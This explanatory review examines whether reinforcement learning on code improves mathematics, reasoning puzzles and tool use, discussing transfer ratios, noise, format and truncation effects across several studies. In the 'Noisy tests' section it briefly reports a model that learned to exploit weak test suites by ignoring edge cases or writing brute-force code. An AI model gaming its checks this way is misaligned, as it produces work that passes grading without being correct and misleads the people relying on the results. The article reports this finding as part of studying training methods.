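# Does reinforcement learning on code improve other skills? Evidence on transfer to mathematics, general reasoning and non-software agent tasks

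## What transfer means and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Programming is a common subject for reinforcement learning because a computer can run the model's program and immediately check whether it works. A verifiable reward is a score computed by a program, such as a test suite or an answer checker, rather than given by a person or a judging model. An execution reward is a verifiable reward that comes from running the model's own code.

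Reinforcement learning on code usually makes models better at programming, but not necessarily at anything else. Researchers use the term transfer when training on one kind of task (the source domain) changes performance on a different kind (the target domain). If performance gets worse, the effect is called interference. The amount of transfer largely determines how much can be inferred about a model's other abilities from a fast rise in its coding scores. Most controlled experiments use small or mid-sized open models. The largest laboratories train on many domains at once, so it is hard to attribute any one skill of their models to training on code.

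### The training loop

The developer starts with a collection of problems, each with its own tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the answers differ because it picks every word partly at random. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a well-known version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 32 questions per training step and 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 answers per step. A program then scores the answers. For contest programming problems it runs the code against predefined test cases, and for mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one. DeepSeek also added an equally weighted reward for putting the answer in the required format.

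The last step raises the probability of the better answers, and for this the system needs a measure of "better". DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result is the group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it gives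 +1.62 and −0.54.

Each update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. The update therefore cannot target only the part of the answer that earned the reward. If the model happened to check an edge case in its passing answers and put the result where the grader looks for it, training reinforces both habits. Either habit could then show up on a geometry problem, which makes transfer plausible but also hard to interpret.

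Groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails give no training signal, since all the advantages are zero. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often this happens. If each attempt passes with probability $q$, a group of $G$ attempts gives no signal with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. For 8 attempts, that is 43% of groups at $q = 0.1$ and 66% at $q = 0.05$. Lopsided but mixed groups get extra weight, because the formula divides by a small standard deviation. A lone pass among 8 attempts has an advantage of about +2.65, while each pass in an even split has an advantage of only +1. The choice of problems therefore matters a good deal. If code training fails to improve mathematics, one possible reason is that the coding problems were too hard for the model to learn much from them.

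### Single answers and long jobs

"Reinforcement learning on code" can refer to two kinds of training. In code RL, the model reads a problem, usually from a programming contest, and writes one answer. In agentic coding RL, it works through a software task over many steps, running commands, reading the output and editing files, and is graded on the final state of the project. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes single-answer training as a one-step decision problem that ends when the model responds. In agentic training, the model acts repeatedly in an environment that it sees only in part and that its actions change.

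For example, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen of Surge AI, a company that sells training data, used agentic training on Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. They used 1,000 tasks in real code repositories and 700 tasks at a command line. The reward was the fraction of requested checks that the finished work passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25. On the repository tasks, the reward dropped to zero if the model broke any test of existing behaviour, even if the work passed every requested check.

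Agentic training also needs a harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and control loop. A model can learn the quirks of one harness, so a good score under an unfamiliar one is a mild form of transfer. However, all six tests in Mehta and colleagues' paper are coding tests, and the researchers ran each one once.

### The ladder of targets

A gain on fresh programming problems is much less surprising than a gain at preparing a budget. The experiments in the following sections test six kinds of target:

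1. Other programming tasks, such as repairing a repository after training on contest problems.
2. Mathematics, mostly competition problems with a short final answer. AIME, an American contest for school students, and MATH500, a set of 500 problems, are the usual tests.
3. General reasoning puzzles, including logic problems and the puzzle collection Reasoning Gym.
4. Knowledge questions, such as the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.
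5. General tool use, where the model searches, queries a database or operates some other service that has nothing to do with software development.
6. Office work, meaning longer jobs with documents, spreadsheets and several applications.

The order is only a rough guide to distance. Contest programming is probably closer to mathematics than to tool use, since both require working out a single answer. Agentic coding may be closer to tool use than to mathematics, because the model has already practiced calling tools and reading their output during training.

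### The transfer ratio

A raw gain is hard to judge alone. Ten points on a mathematics test could be nearly everything that training can add to a given model, or a small part of it. The transfer ratio compares the gain with what direct training achieves:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{source}} - a_0}{a_{\text{target}} - a_0}$$

Transfer can be measured as the ratio $(a_{\text{source}} - a_0)/(a_{\text{target}} - a_0)$, where $a_0$ is the starting model's score, $a_{\text{source}}$ is its score after training on the source domain, and $a_{\text{target}}$ is its score after training on the target domain. All three scores come from the same test in the target domain. Suppose, for example, that a model starts at 40% in mathematics, reaches 52% after reinforcement learning on code, and reaches 60% after the same amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The ratio is 12/20, or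 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that training on code improved the mathematics score as much as training on mathematics did. If training on mathematics helped, a negative ratio means interference, where training on code lowered the score. The ratio is unreliable when direct training adds little. If training on mathematics really adds one point but is measured as adding two because of noise in the test, the ratio comes out at half its true value.

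*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a Transferability Index for models trained on mathematics, which looks similar to a transfer ratio but measures something else. The index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, times 100. It measures how much other skills improve relative to the trained one, so its values should not go in the same table as transfer ratios. A higher index also does not always mean better results on other tasks. One version of the paper's 14-billion-parameter model, which learned by imitating worked solutions, scored 741.5 on the index for other reasoning tasks. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6, even though it did better on three of the four tests in that group. The 741.5 comes almost entirely from dividing a large gain on one planning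 test, from 10.7% to 69.3%, by a small gain in mathematics.

When training happens in stages, comparing scores before and after a stage is more useful. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trains a model on one field, then on a second, and measures the change in the first-field score over the second stage. A negative change means that the second stage damaged the first skill.

### What a sound experiment needs

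Every run should start from the same model checkpoint, because the starting point strongly affects the gain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested many published models under uniform conditions. Three reinforcement learning recipes raised the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Most of the recipes applied to a smaller model, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, produced no meaningful improvement.

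DeepSeek's R1-Zero model was trained with reinforcement learning on a mix of mathematics, code and logic data. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, but because the data was mixed, the result doesn't show what code contributed.

**A comparison run trained on the target** is needed for the denominator of the transfer ratio. Recent results also make a strong case for a further run on something unrelated. *When Domains Interact* reports that a 4-billion-parameter base model gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four domains it trained on, puzzles included. Its logic and puzzle scores barely moved unless it trained on those domains directly. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with rewards from a judging model, nearly matched mathematics training on both mathematics and code. A mathematics gain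 after code RL in a small base model may therefore have little to do with the code.

*GlyphBench* (2026) uses roughly the right design for measuring transfer. It compares code-trained, mathematics-trained and game-trained models on identical Reasoning Gym problems, and scores them the same way within each limit on answer length. However, learning was slower and noisier in the code run than in the mathematics run, so models can learn different amounts from equal training.

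A reliable measurement needs several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. One of the two sources of randomness is the test. Each year's AIME combines two papers of 15 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. A model that gets half of the 30 problems right has a standard error of about 9 points on a single pass, compared with about 2 on a 500-problem test. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores spread by 5 to 15 points across seeds. They recommend at least ten runs for small tests. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) points out that AIME 2025 also has 30 problems, so switching to it does not help.

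The other source of noise is variation between training runs, which repeating the test does not reduce. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter base model, most scores had a standard deviation of one to three points over three training seeds, but it reached 5.6 for one mathematics score and 6.9 for one code score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for reasoning in Greek, estimates that a reliable comparison would take about 11 training runs per condition for an effect of 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2. Almost no group has the resources for 40 runs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) averages its transfer results over four runs, which is decent practice, but a difference of two or three points would still be doubtful.

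An automatic grader can mark a correct solution wrong because the model wrote the answer in an unexpected form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this weakness for mathematics. One model in the Greek study left out the line that the grader reads in 70% of its answers, and a targeted repair cut the rate to 26%. Scores can also fall because of truncation, when an answer is cut off at the length limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. In *GlyphBench*, training on mathematics and training on code each shortened the model's answers in its own domain. If this shortening carries over to other tests, a model can score higher under a tight limit simply because it finishes more of its answers. Experimenters should therefore report how many answers the grader could not read and how many were cut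 off, both before and after training.

### The earlier belief about code in pretraining

The idea that code makes language models better reasoners is older than this kind of training. In 2022 Fu and Khot speculated that code in the pretraining data partly explained the improvement between two generations of GPT-3 models. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) tested the idea and found that a model pretrained on text and code beat text-only models on most reasoning tasks. But the mixed model had also seen more data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion by the count of Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). Two 2024 studies were better controlled. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pretrained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters and reported relative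 gains from code of up to 8.2% in language reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge. Petty and colleagues varied the share of code in the pretraining data of models with about 374 million parameters, using five seeds for each mixture. They found that more code helped with arithmetic and with turning sentences into formal notation but hurt on some tests of language and factual knowledge.

None of this settles whether reinforcement learning on code improves other skills. In pretraining, the model learns to predict billions of tokens of code that people wrote, and developers choose how much code to mix with ordinary text. In reinforcement learning, a model that has already seen a great deal of code learns from scores on its own attempts, often at a few thousand problems or fewer. The proposed mechanisms differ too. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that code-heavy pretraining helps small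 models produce well-formed tool calls because brackets, quotation marks and key names are so common in source code. That explanation depends on how often those symbols appear in the training text, and an execution reward adds no such text. Code-heavy pretraining may also make a model better at using tools before reinforcement learning begins, so someone comparing two finished models could easily mistake that advantage for an effect of reinforcement learning.

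## Code-only training tested on competition mathematics: Magistral

*Magistral* (June 2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, includes one of the few experiments that let readers calculate the transfer ratio between code and mathematics in both directions. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint, once on mathematics problems only and once on programming problems only. It then tested both versions on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of recent contest programming problems. The report describes the experiment in one paragraph and one small table.

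| Version of the 24B model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| After mathematics-only training | 62.5 | 38.3 |
| After code-only training | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Training on code or mathematics alone also produced large gains in the other domain. Code-only training raised the AIME score by 17.5 points, compared with 30.3 for mathematics-only training, a transfer ratio of about 0.58. Mathematics-only training raised the LiveCodeBench score by 15.6 points, compared with 20.0 for code-only training, a ratio of 0.78.

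### What the two runs involved

Mistral's general recipe gives a fair idea of the training. The company started with about 700,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. It had a model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those the model never solved or solved too often. It also collected 35,000 contest programming problems, counting Python and C++ versions of the same problem separately. An answer in the required format earned 0.1, and a correct one earned a further 0.9. Code counted as correct if it passed all of 20 tests picked at random from those available. If the two runs used these datasets, they had similar amounts of data and nearly all-or-nothing rewards.

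Mistral used the same system prompt (the standing instructions before each problem) for mathematics and code problems, which probably helps transfer. The prompt tells the model to draft its thinking at any length and then write a short summary with the answer. A model trained only on code would therefore have practiced the general routine it needs for mathematics, except for putting the final result in a marked box, which only mathematics answers required.

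The AIME gain of 17.5 points, or about five of the 30 problems, is too large to be noise in the test. In its main results, Mistral averaged AIME scores over 64 runs of the test, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AceReason-Nemotron* reduces the standard error on AIME 2024 to 0.7 points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Mistral reports only one training run per condition. But a gain this large would be unlikely even if scores varied as much as the noisiest ones in the ParetoRSI-Gym experiments, which had a standard deviation of about 7 points across seeds.

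### What the experiment leaves open

The bigger problem is that there was no third run on an unrelated subject. Mistral's checkpoint might have improved at mathematics whatever it trained on, as the base model in *When Domains Interact* did. Part of the 17.5 points may therefore have little to do with programming, although AIME is much harder than MATH500, the test used in that study.

Mistral also identifies the starting checkpoint only as "the 24B model". Its AIME score of 32.2 is higher than the 26.8 that the company's larger model, Mistral Medium 3, scored before any reinforcement learning for reasoning. The 24B checkpoint may therefore have already had some reasoning training, and the effect of code training on a model without any could be larger or smaller.

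Other models also may not respond the same way. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that identical mathematics training changed the performance of a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding code to the Qwen3 model's training improved its coding but not all of its other skills. Other models trained only on code have gained much less in mathematics than Mistral's.

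Finally, the experiment did not test skills outside mathematics and programming. Mistral did run such tests on the larger Magistral Medium after its full training. Its score on an internal test of function calling, which means calling outside tools correctly, rose from 87.2 to 87.4, and its instruction-following score rose from 86.8 to 87.4. Both scores started high and had limited room to rise, but the same model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8 to 73.6, so a large gain in competition mathematics can evidently come with almost no change in tool use.

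### Is the transfer lopsided?

Training on code added 17.5 points in mathematics, more than the 15.6 points that training on mathematics added in code. Mistral's two ratios suggest that mathematics helps code more than the reverse, but only because direct training added so much more on AIME than on LiveCodeBench. The ratios would be equal if the code-trained model had scored 55.8 on AIME instead of 49.7, and a different random seed might be enough to produce that six-point difference.

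Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for a real asymmetry, although on an unusual task. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, they trained the small open model Qwen3-1.7B to pick the best of several candidate solutions instead of writing its own. Each training prompt contained a problem and up to 16 candidates, at most half of them correct, and the model earned a reward for choosing a correct one. They trained one version on mathematics and another on code. They then compared both with the original model, which received the same instructions but no extra training, and averaged the results over eight runs.

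When the candidates came from Qwen3-1.7B itself, the mathematics-trained version gained an average of 13.9 points on three mathematics contests and the code-trained version gained 4.7, for a ratio of 0.34. On LiveCodeBench v6, a newer edition of the test, mathematics training added 1.7 points and code training added 2.1, for a ratio of 0.82. The 0.82 is uncertain because both gains are small. With candidates from the larger Qwen3-4B, the mathematics-trained version gained 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench and the code-trained version only 0.7, for a ratio of about 2. The ratio from code to mathematics stays low, at 0.34, 0.40 and 0.22 for candidates from three sizes of model. But those figures all come from the same two trained models, and judging solutions is a different skill from producing them.

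Toshniwal and colleagues say the asymmetry they found is consistent with results from AceReason-Nemotron, a pair of models from Chen's team at Nvidia. The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Chen's team trained the models, which have 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on code. The mathematics stage raised LiveCodeBench v5 scores by 6.8 points in the smaller model and 5.5 in the larger. The code stage then barely changed the mathematics scores. AIME 2024 moved by +1.0 points in the smaller model and −0.9 in the larger, and AIME 2025 by −0.8 and +0.5.

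Mathematics training had raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 55.5 to 65.9 before code training began, so the model may already have learned whatever code could have taught it about mathematics. A fair two-way test would also report mathematics scores for a copy trained on code first. In the published figures, code training didn't damage mathematics performance, and mathematics training produced a good part of the coding gains. On LiveCodeBench v5, mathematics training accounts for 48% of the smaller model's total gain and 69% of the larger model's. On the newer v6 problems, the shares are 35% and 43%.

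*ROSS*, by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a replication on a recent model, although its purpose was to test whether a model can learn more from answers it wrote earlier in training. As a starting point, they ran separate mathematics and code training on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. They published enough scores to calculate both ratios. Code training raised the average of three mathematics contests from 72.8 to 74.2, while mathematics training raised it to 75.2. Mathematics training raised the average of two programming tests from 39.7 to 41.2, while code training raised it to 42.1.

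| Comparison | Code to mathematics: gain in points | Transfer ratio | Mathematics to code: gain in points | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral*, 24B model | 17.5 | 0.58 | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| Toshniwal and colleagues, choosing among Qwen3-1.7B's answers | 4.7 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| *ROSS*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.4 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

The 0.58 in *ROSS* matches Mistral's 0.58 mostly by luck. Direct training added less than 2.5 points in each subject, so small errors change these ratios a lot. Results also varied widely between tests. Code training raised the AIME 2025 score by 4.0 points, more than mathematics training did, but it raised AIME 2026 by only 0.4 and lowered the third contest by 0.2. Mathematics training added 3.5 points on one programming test and lost 0.5 on LiveCodeBench. The code data came from CodeI/O, which trains models to predict the inputs and outputs of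 programs, whereas code training usually has them write programs that pass tests. The result still suggests that some transfer persists in a much stronger model, but it provides very little evidence on whether transfer is stronger in one direction than the other.

In all three comparisons, the ratio is higher from mathematics to code than from code to mathematics. This may be because the code runs were less effective. A weak code run lowers the code-to-mathematics ratio because the model has less new skill to carry over. It also raises the mathematics-to-code ratio because the gain from direct code training is the denominator. If Mistral's code run had been 25% more effective on both tests, it would have added 21.9 points on AIME and 25.0 on LiveCodeBench. The ratios would then have been 0.72 from code to mathematics and 0.62 from mathematics to code, reversing the apparent advantage of mathematics.

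### Noisy tests

There are good reasons to suspect that code runs are often weaker. Toshniwal and colleagues give the less reliable reward as one reason for the smaller gains in code generally. A buggy program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a sound one can fail because of a formatting problem or a runtime error, whereas a short mathematical answer is easier to check. They also cite the wider range of things that a judge of code has to consider. They don't directly use the reward problem to explain the asymmetry, but it would produce one in the way just described. In their training curves, accuracy on code was noisier than on mathematics and stopped improving earlier. The similar contrast in *GlyphBench* arose with 100 fixed problems per subject, so a larger supply of mathematics problems can't be the cause there.

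Chen and colleagues tested the effect of bad rewards more directly. In one experiment, they added programming problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, and the model stopped improving at a lower level. In another, they added problems with weak tests that accepted wrong programs, and accuracy on the evaluation set dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore edge cases or to write brute-force solutions that were too slow for stricter tests.

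*ROSS* found a different kind of noise, in answers that had already passed the automatic check. A second language model reviewed these answers and marked passages not worth imitating. Over the first 100 training steps, it excluded 26% of the text in the code answers it accepted, compared with 10% in the mathematics answers. Most of the code answers with excluded passages contained needless detours. Because training reinforces whole answers, a code run like this one reinforces more padding than a mathematics run would. The figures depend on the reviewing model's judgment, and the code tasks again came from CodeI/O.

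Noisy rewards clearly can hold back learning from code, but these experiments do not show whether they also hold back transfer to mathematics. One way to test this would be to run code training twice from the same checkpoint, once with clean tests and once with faulty ones, and evaluate both models on AIME. If the noisy-test explanation is right, cleaner tests should raise the AIME score and narrow the gap between the two ratios.

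### Why the subjects help each other at all

The explanation may simply be that the two subjects overlap. Contest programming involves a lot of counting, number theory and combinatorics, so a model that improves at these in one subject should improve at them in the other. Chen and colleagues sorted the LiveCodeBench problems by topic, using human labels where they existed and another language model's labels elsewhere. Mathematics-only training helped most on mathematical topics such as counting and combinatorics. The later code training brought significant further gains on string handling, graphs and simulation, which depend more on implementation.

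However, mathematics training improved accuracy on every topic, including those with little mathematical content, such as string problems. Shared topics can explain why some gains were larger than others, but they don't explain the gains on string problems.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, argue that training improves reasoning in general. The paper is mainly about a training method that allows larger changes at the points in an answer where the model is least certain, since these tend to be turning points in the reasoning. An appendix compares mathematics training with code training and finds that each significantly improves performance in the other domain, as measured by AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for mathematics and LiveCodeBench v5 for code. On individual problems, difficulty predicted improvement better than topic did, and the largest gains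 tended to come on problems that the original model already solved fairly often.

Liu and colleagues read the improved answers and saw clearer structure, more care with edge cases and fewer final answers that contradicted earlier steps, but no fundamentally new knowledge. The extra care was especially visible after code training, which makes sense because a program that mishandles a boundary case fails its tests. The same habit should help with counting problems. This argument is plausible, but it rests partly on the researchers' own reading of the answers. Better reliability on half-solved problems could also come from simpler changes, such as finishing more answers within the length limit.

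AceReason-Nemotron provides some evidence against the idea that training only makes existing skills more reliable. After the full sequence of training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 30 LiveCodeBench v5 problems that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. But the training included both code and mathematics, so the result is more informative about reinforcement learning as a whole than about transfer between the two subjects.

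Two 2026 studies show that a model can learn skills that are not specific to the subject it trains on. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* trained models to solve problems over several rounds with comments from a teacher. Models trained this way on mathematics scored about the same as before on LiveCodeBench when they had one attempt, but did notably better when they could respond to feedback. The habit of using feedback carried over, with no sign of greater programming skill.

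*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns from a stronger teacher model's predictions for the same text. Training on code prompts alone generally improved the small models' mathematics, and so did training on science prompts. The choice of subject mattered less than the choice of teacher. These gains are weaker support for a general-reasoning explanation of Mistral's result, because the mathematical ability came from the teacher. With an execution reward there is no teacher, so any gain in mathematics must come from the model's own attempts at writing programs.

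Code training could also improve mathematics by teaching a model to think for longer before it answers, even if the model learns nothing mathematical. To see what had changed during training, Mistral shifted the final weights of a 24-billion-parameter model along the main directions in which training had moved them. One of those directions controlled the length of the answers, and between about 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the average reward rose with the logarithm of the length. This explanation would also fit the flat AIME scores during AceReason-Nemotron's code stage, since mathematics training had already lengthened that model's answers.

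Length cannot fully explain the gains, though, since the training rewards in *GlyphBench* rose even as the answers got shorter. Mistral could narrow down the role of length with little effort by publishing the average length of its code-trained model's AIME answers and retesting all three versions of the model with the same cap on their thinking.

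## Reasoning or answer format: what a gain outside code consists of

Answer length is one of several factors that can change a mathematics score without any change in mathematical skill. A gain outside programming may come from better reasoning, from answers that the grader can now parse, or from answers that now end before the length limit.

### One code dataset, two opposite results

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, gave the same code training to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, which had only been pretrained, and the instruct model, which its developers had also trained to follow instructions. The training set held about 12,000 programming problems, most from a collection of algorithmic problems and the rest from the exercise site LeetCode. A program earned 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for format.

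Both versions improved at programming. The base model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, rose from 70.1% to 80.5%. Outside programming, their scores mostly moved in opposite directions. The table gives their scores before training and after 240 steps. In Countdown, the model combines a given set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target number. In Knights and Knaves, it works out who is lying, and in ZebraLogic it fills in a grid from clues.

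| Test | Base model, before | Base model, after code RL | Instruct model, before | Instruct model, after code RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.40 | 50.80 | 69.00 | 72.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 16.67 |
| Countdown | 1.05 | 0.04 | 24.35 | 22.59 |
| Knights and Knaves | 17.86 | 13.85 | 10.14 | 17.57 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.27 | 31.24 | 31.50 | 32.14 |

The instruct model gained on four of the five tests, while the base model lost on four. Li and colleagues looked at the base model's outputs and concluded that the rigid structure of the code data had made its answers less flexible. On other tasks, it wrote answers in inconsistent formats, and the grader could not extract the correct ones. If they are right, some of the points lost on MATH500 were for problems the model had solved. Their explanation is based on reading outputs, though, not on a count of unreadable answers.

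The only gain in the base model's column also supports the format explanation. Before this training, the base model scored 0.27% on ZebraLogic, against 31.5% for the instruct version, probably more because it could not present a completed grid than because it could not reason about the clues. Every kind of training that Li and colleagues tried on the base model raised this score to at least 18%, including training on Countdown arithmetic alone. Code training added 31.0 points and direct training on logic grids added 34.3, a transfer ratio of 0.90. At face value, this is some of the strongest transfer from code in the literature, but the gain probably consists largely of learning to present an answer in the required format.

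Results from mixed training support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on code and logic puzzles together, with no mathematics problems, it scored 60.6% on MATH500, which is above its starting score but below the 67.6% it reached with the puzzles alone. The code data therefore did not destroy the model's mathematical ability. Adding practice at answering something other than programming problems was enough to turn the loss into a gain.

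Training seems to change the instruct model's way of answering less than the base model's, whether the training is on code or another task. Training on Countdown arithmetic puzzles cut the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, but the instruct model's only from 82.9% to 79.9%. The base model's drop probably reflects a change in how it answers, since 10,000 such puzzles are unlikely to have erased two thirds of its programming ability.

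Format alone can greatly change a model's score. Li and colleagues tested an instruct model trained on Knights and Knaves, changing only the template, the fixed wording placed around each question. The model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the template used in training and 1.8% with the template that Qwen models normally use. That is a difference of about 71 points, while most transfer effects in this field are under 20.

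The instruct model's gains are still uncertain. Its AIME gain is a single problem out of 30. The paper's AIME scores are also unreliable, since it lists one puzzle-trained base model at 20.0% in one table and 10.0% in another under the same template. The MATH500 gain of 3 points is not much larger than the standard error of about 2 points on each score. The transfer ratio from code also depends on which mathematics training it is compared with. The ratio is 0.83 against one set of mathematics problems, which raised the instruct model to 72.6%, and 0.54 against a larger mathematics mixture, which raised it to 74.6%.

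According to an appendix in the paper that tracks scores during training, code data hurt mathematics in both models, and hurt the base model more. This is hard to reconcile with the instruct model's gain on MATH500, unless the gain depends on which checkpoint is chosen. It is safer to conclude that the instruct model avoided most of the damage than that code made it better at mathematics.

### Answers that never finish

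*GlyphBench* starts from a stronger and more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, which already solves about 85% of AIME 2025 problems. A model like this can easily put its answer in a box, but it often fails to stop in time.

The researchers trained one copy on 100 programming problems, one on 100 difficult mathematics problems with numerical answers, and one on 100 text-based game tasks. A program earned a reward only if it passed every supplied test. They then tested all the models on the same 3,100 Reasoning Gym puzzles, covering 31 kinds of task. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer.

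| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning Gym accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.04 | – |
| After code training | 58.98 | 2.9 |
| After mathematics training | 62.29 | 6.3 |
| After game training | 63.48 | 7.4 |

Code training helped, but less than half as much as mathematics training did. The game-trained model beat the code-trained one by 4.51 points (95% interval 3.62 to 5.40) and the mathematics-trained one by 1.19 (0.38 to 2.02). No transfer ratio can be calculated, because nobody trained a copy of the model on Reasoning Gym itself.

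Those intervals cover only test noise, and each condition had one training run. A gap of 4.5 points would probably exceed the variation between training seeds typical in the ParetoRSI-Gym experiments, but the 1.2-point lead of games over mathematics and the 2.9 points that code added might not.

Truncation makes all of these gains harder to interpret. The original model hit the length limit on 22.55% of its answers, and the game-trained model on only 6.54%. Average answer length also fell, from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The game-trained model thus finished 16 more answers in every hundred. If it got a little under half of those right, they would account for its entire gain of 7.4 points, without any improvement on the puzzles that the original model already finished. Code and mathematics training also reduced truncation, so the same doubt applies to their gains. The researchers point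 out that truncation alone does not explain why the three kinds of training differ, since all three reduced it.

Raising the token limit above 8,000 narrows the gap only slowly, which suggests that the original model did not merely need more room. The game-trained model led by 2.2 points at a limit of about 2,000 tokens, 9.2 at 8,000, 8.4 at 16,000 and 7.4 at 32,000. Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 raised the original model's accuracy by less than two points. Many of its longest answers would probably have stayed wrong even with more tokens. Teaching a model to abandon a hopeless approach, or to stop checking a result it already has, is useful. Whether this counts as better reasoning is partly a matter of definition, but it is not the same as learning new mathematics.

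The ranking of the models also depends on the token limit. The mathematics-trained model scored higher at 2,000 tokens and at 8,000, which is an ordinary choice of limit. The difference was too small to show which model was better at 16,000, and the game-trained model scored higher at 32,000. The ranking depends on the scoring as well. If one correct attempt out of three is enough to solve a puzzle, the two models are about level, at 74.7% for the mathematics-trained model and 74.2% for the game-trained one.

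The researchers also tested both models on 183 competition mathematics problems with a limit of 65,500 tokens. The game-trained model scored 78.4% and the original model 78.6%, so a gain of more than seven points on reasoning puzzles came with no gain in competition mathematics. Most of these problems are much harder than the puzzles, so the result does not prove that the puzzle gain came from finishing on time. But it fits that explanation, and it is a reason not to treat "reasoning" as a single quantity that rises or falls on every task at once.

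### The same gains without any code

Format and truncation can explain how a score rises, but not whether training on code caused the rise. *Where and What to Reward?* is relevant to that question even though none of its runs trained on a programming dataset. All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same training method and the same number of prompts, 5,000. The prompts came from different sources: competition mathematics, questions collected from the web (mostly scientific and technical), or ordinary chat requests. The reward also varied. Some runs checked responses against a known answer, while others used a reward model, which scores a whole response by how much people would like it, without using a correct answer.

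The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics or code scores. Across eight combinations, MATH500 rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%, and HumanEval from 58.5% to between 78.0% and 84.2%. The mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming, yet models trained on them with checked answers gained 24.4 and 25.7 points on HumanEval. Training on chat prompts added 23.8 points. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, but the chat-trained model came within a point of the mathematics-trained one on MATH500. Just 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain, bringing MATH500 to 76.4% and HumanEval to 83.5%.

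To test whether the base model could already solve the problems and only had to learn how to present its answers, the researchers had another language model classify each wrong answer on MATH500 as a format or reasoning error. They then applied stricter rules to its verdicts and checked the remaining format errors by hand. Before training, 1.8% of all answers had sound reasoning in a bad format, and 26.6% had faulty reasoning. In the four trained models they examined most closely, format errors fell to between 0.4% and 0.8%, and reasoning errors to between 19.6% and 21.6%. Better formatting can therefore account for at most 1.4 points of the gains, which ranged from 6.0 to 8.2 points.

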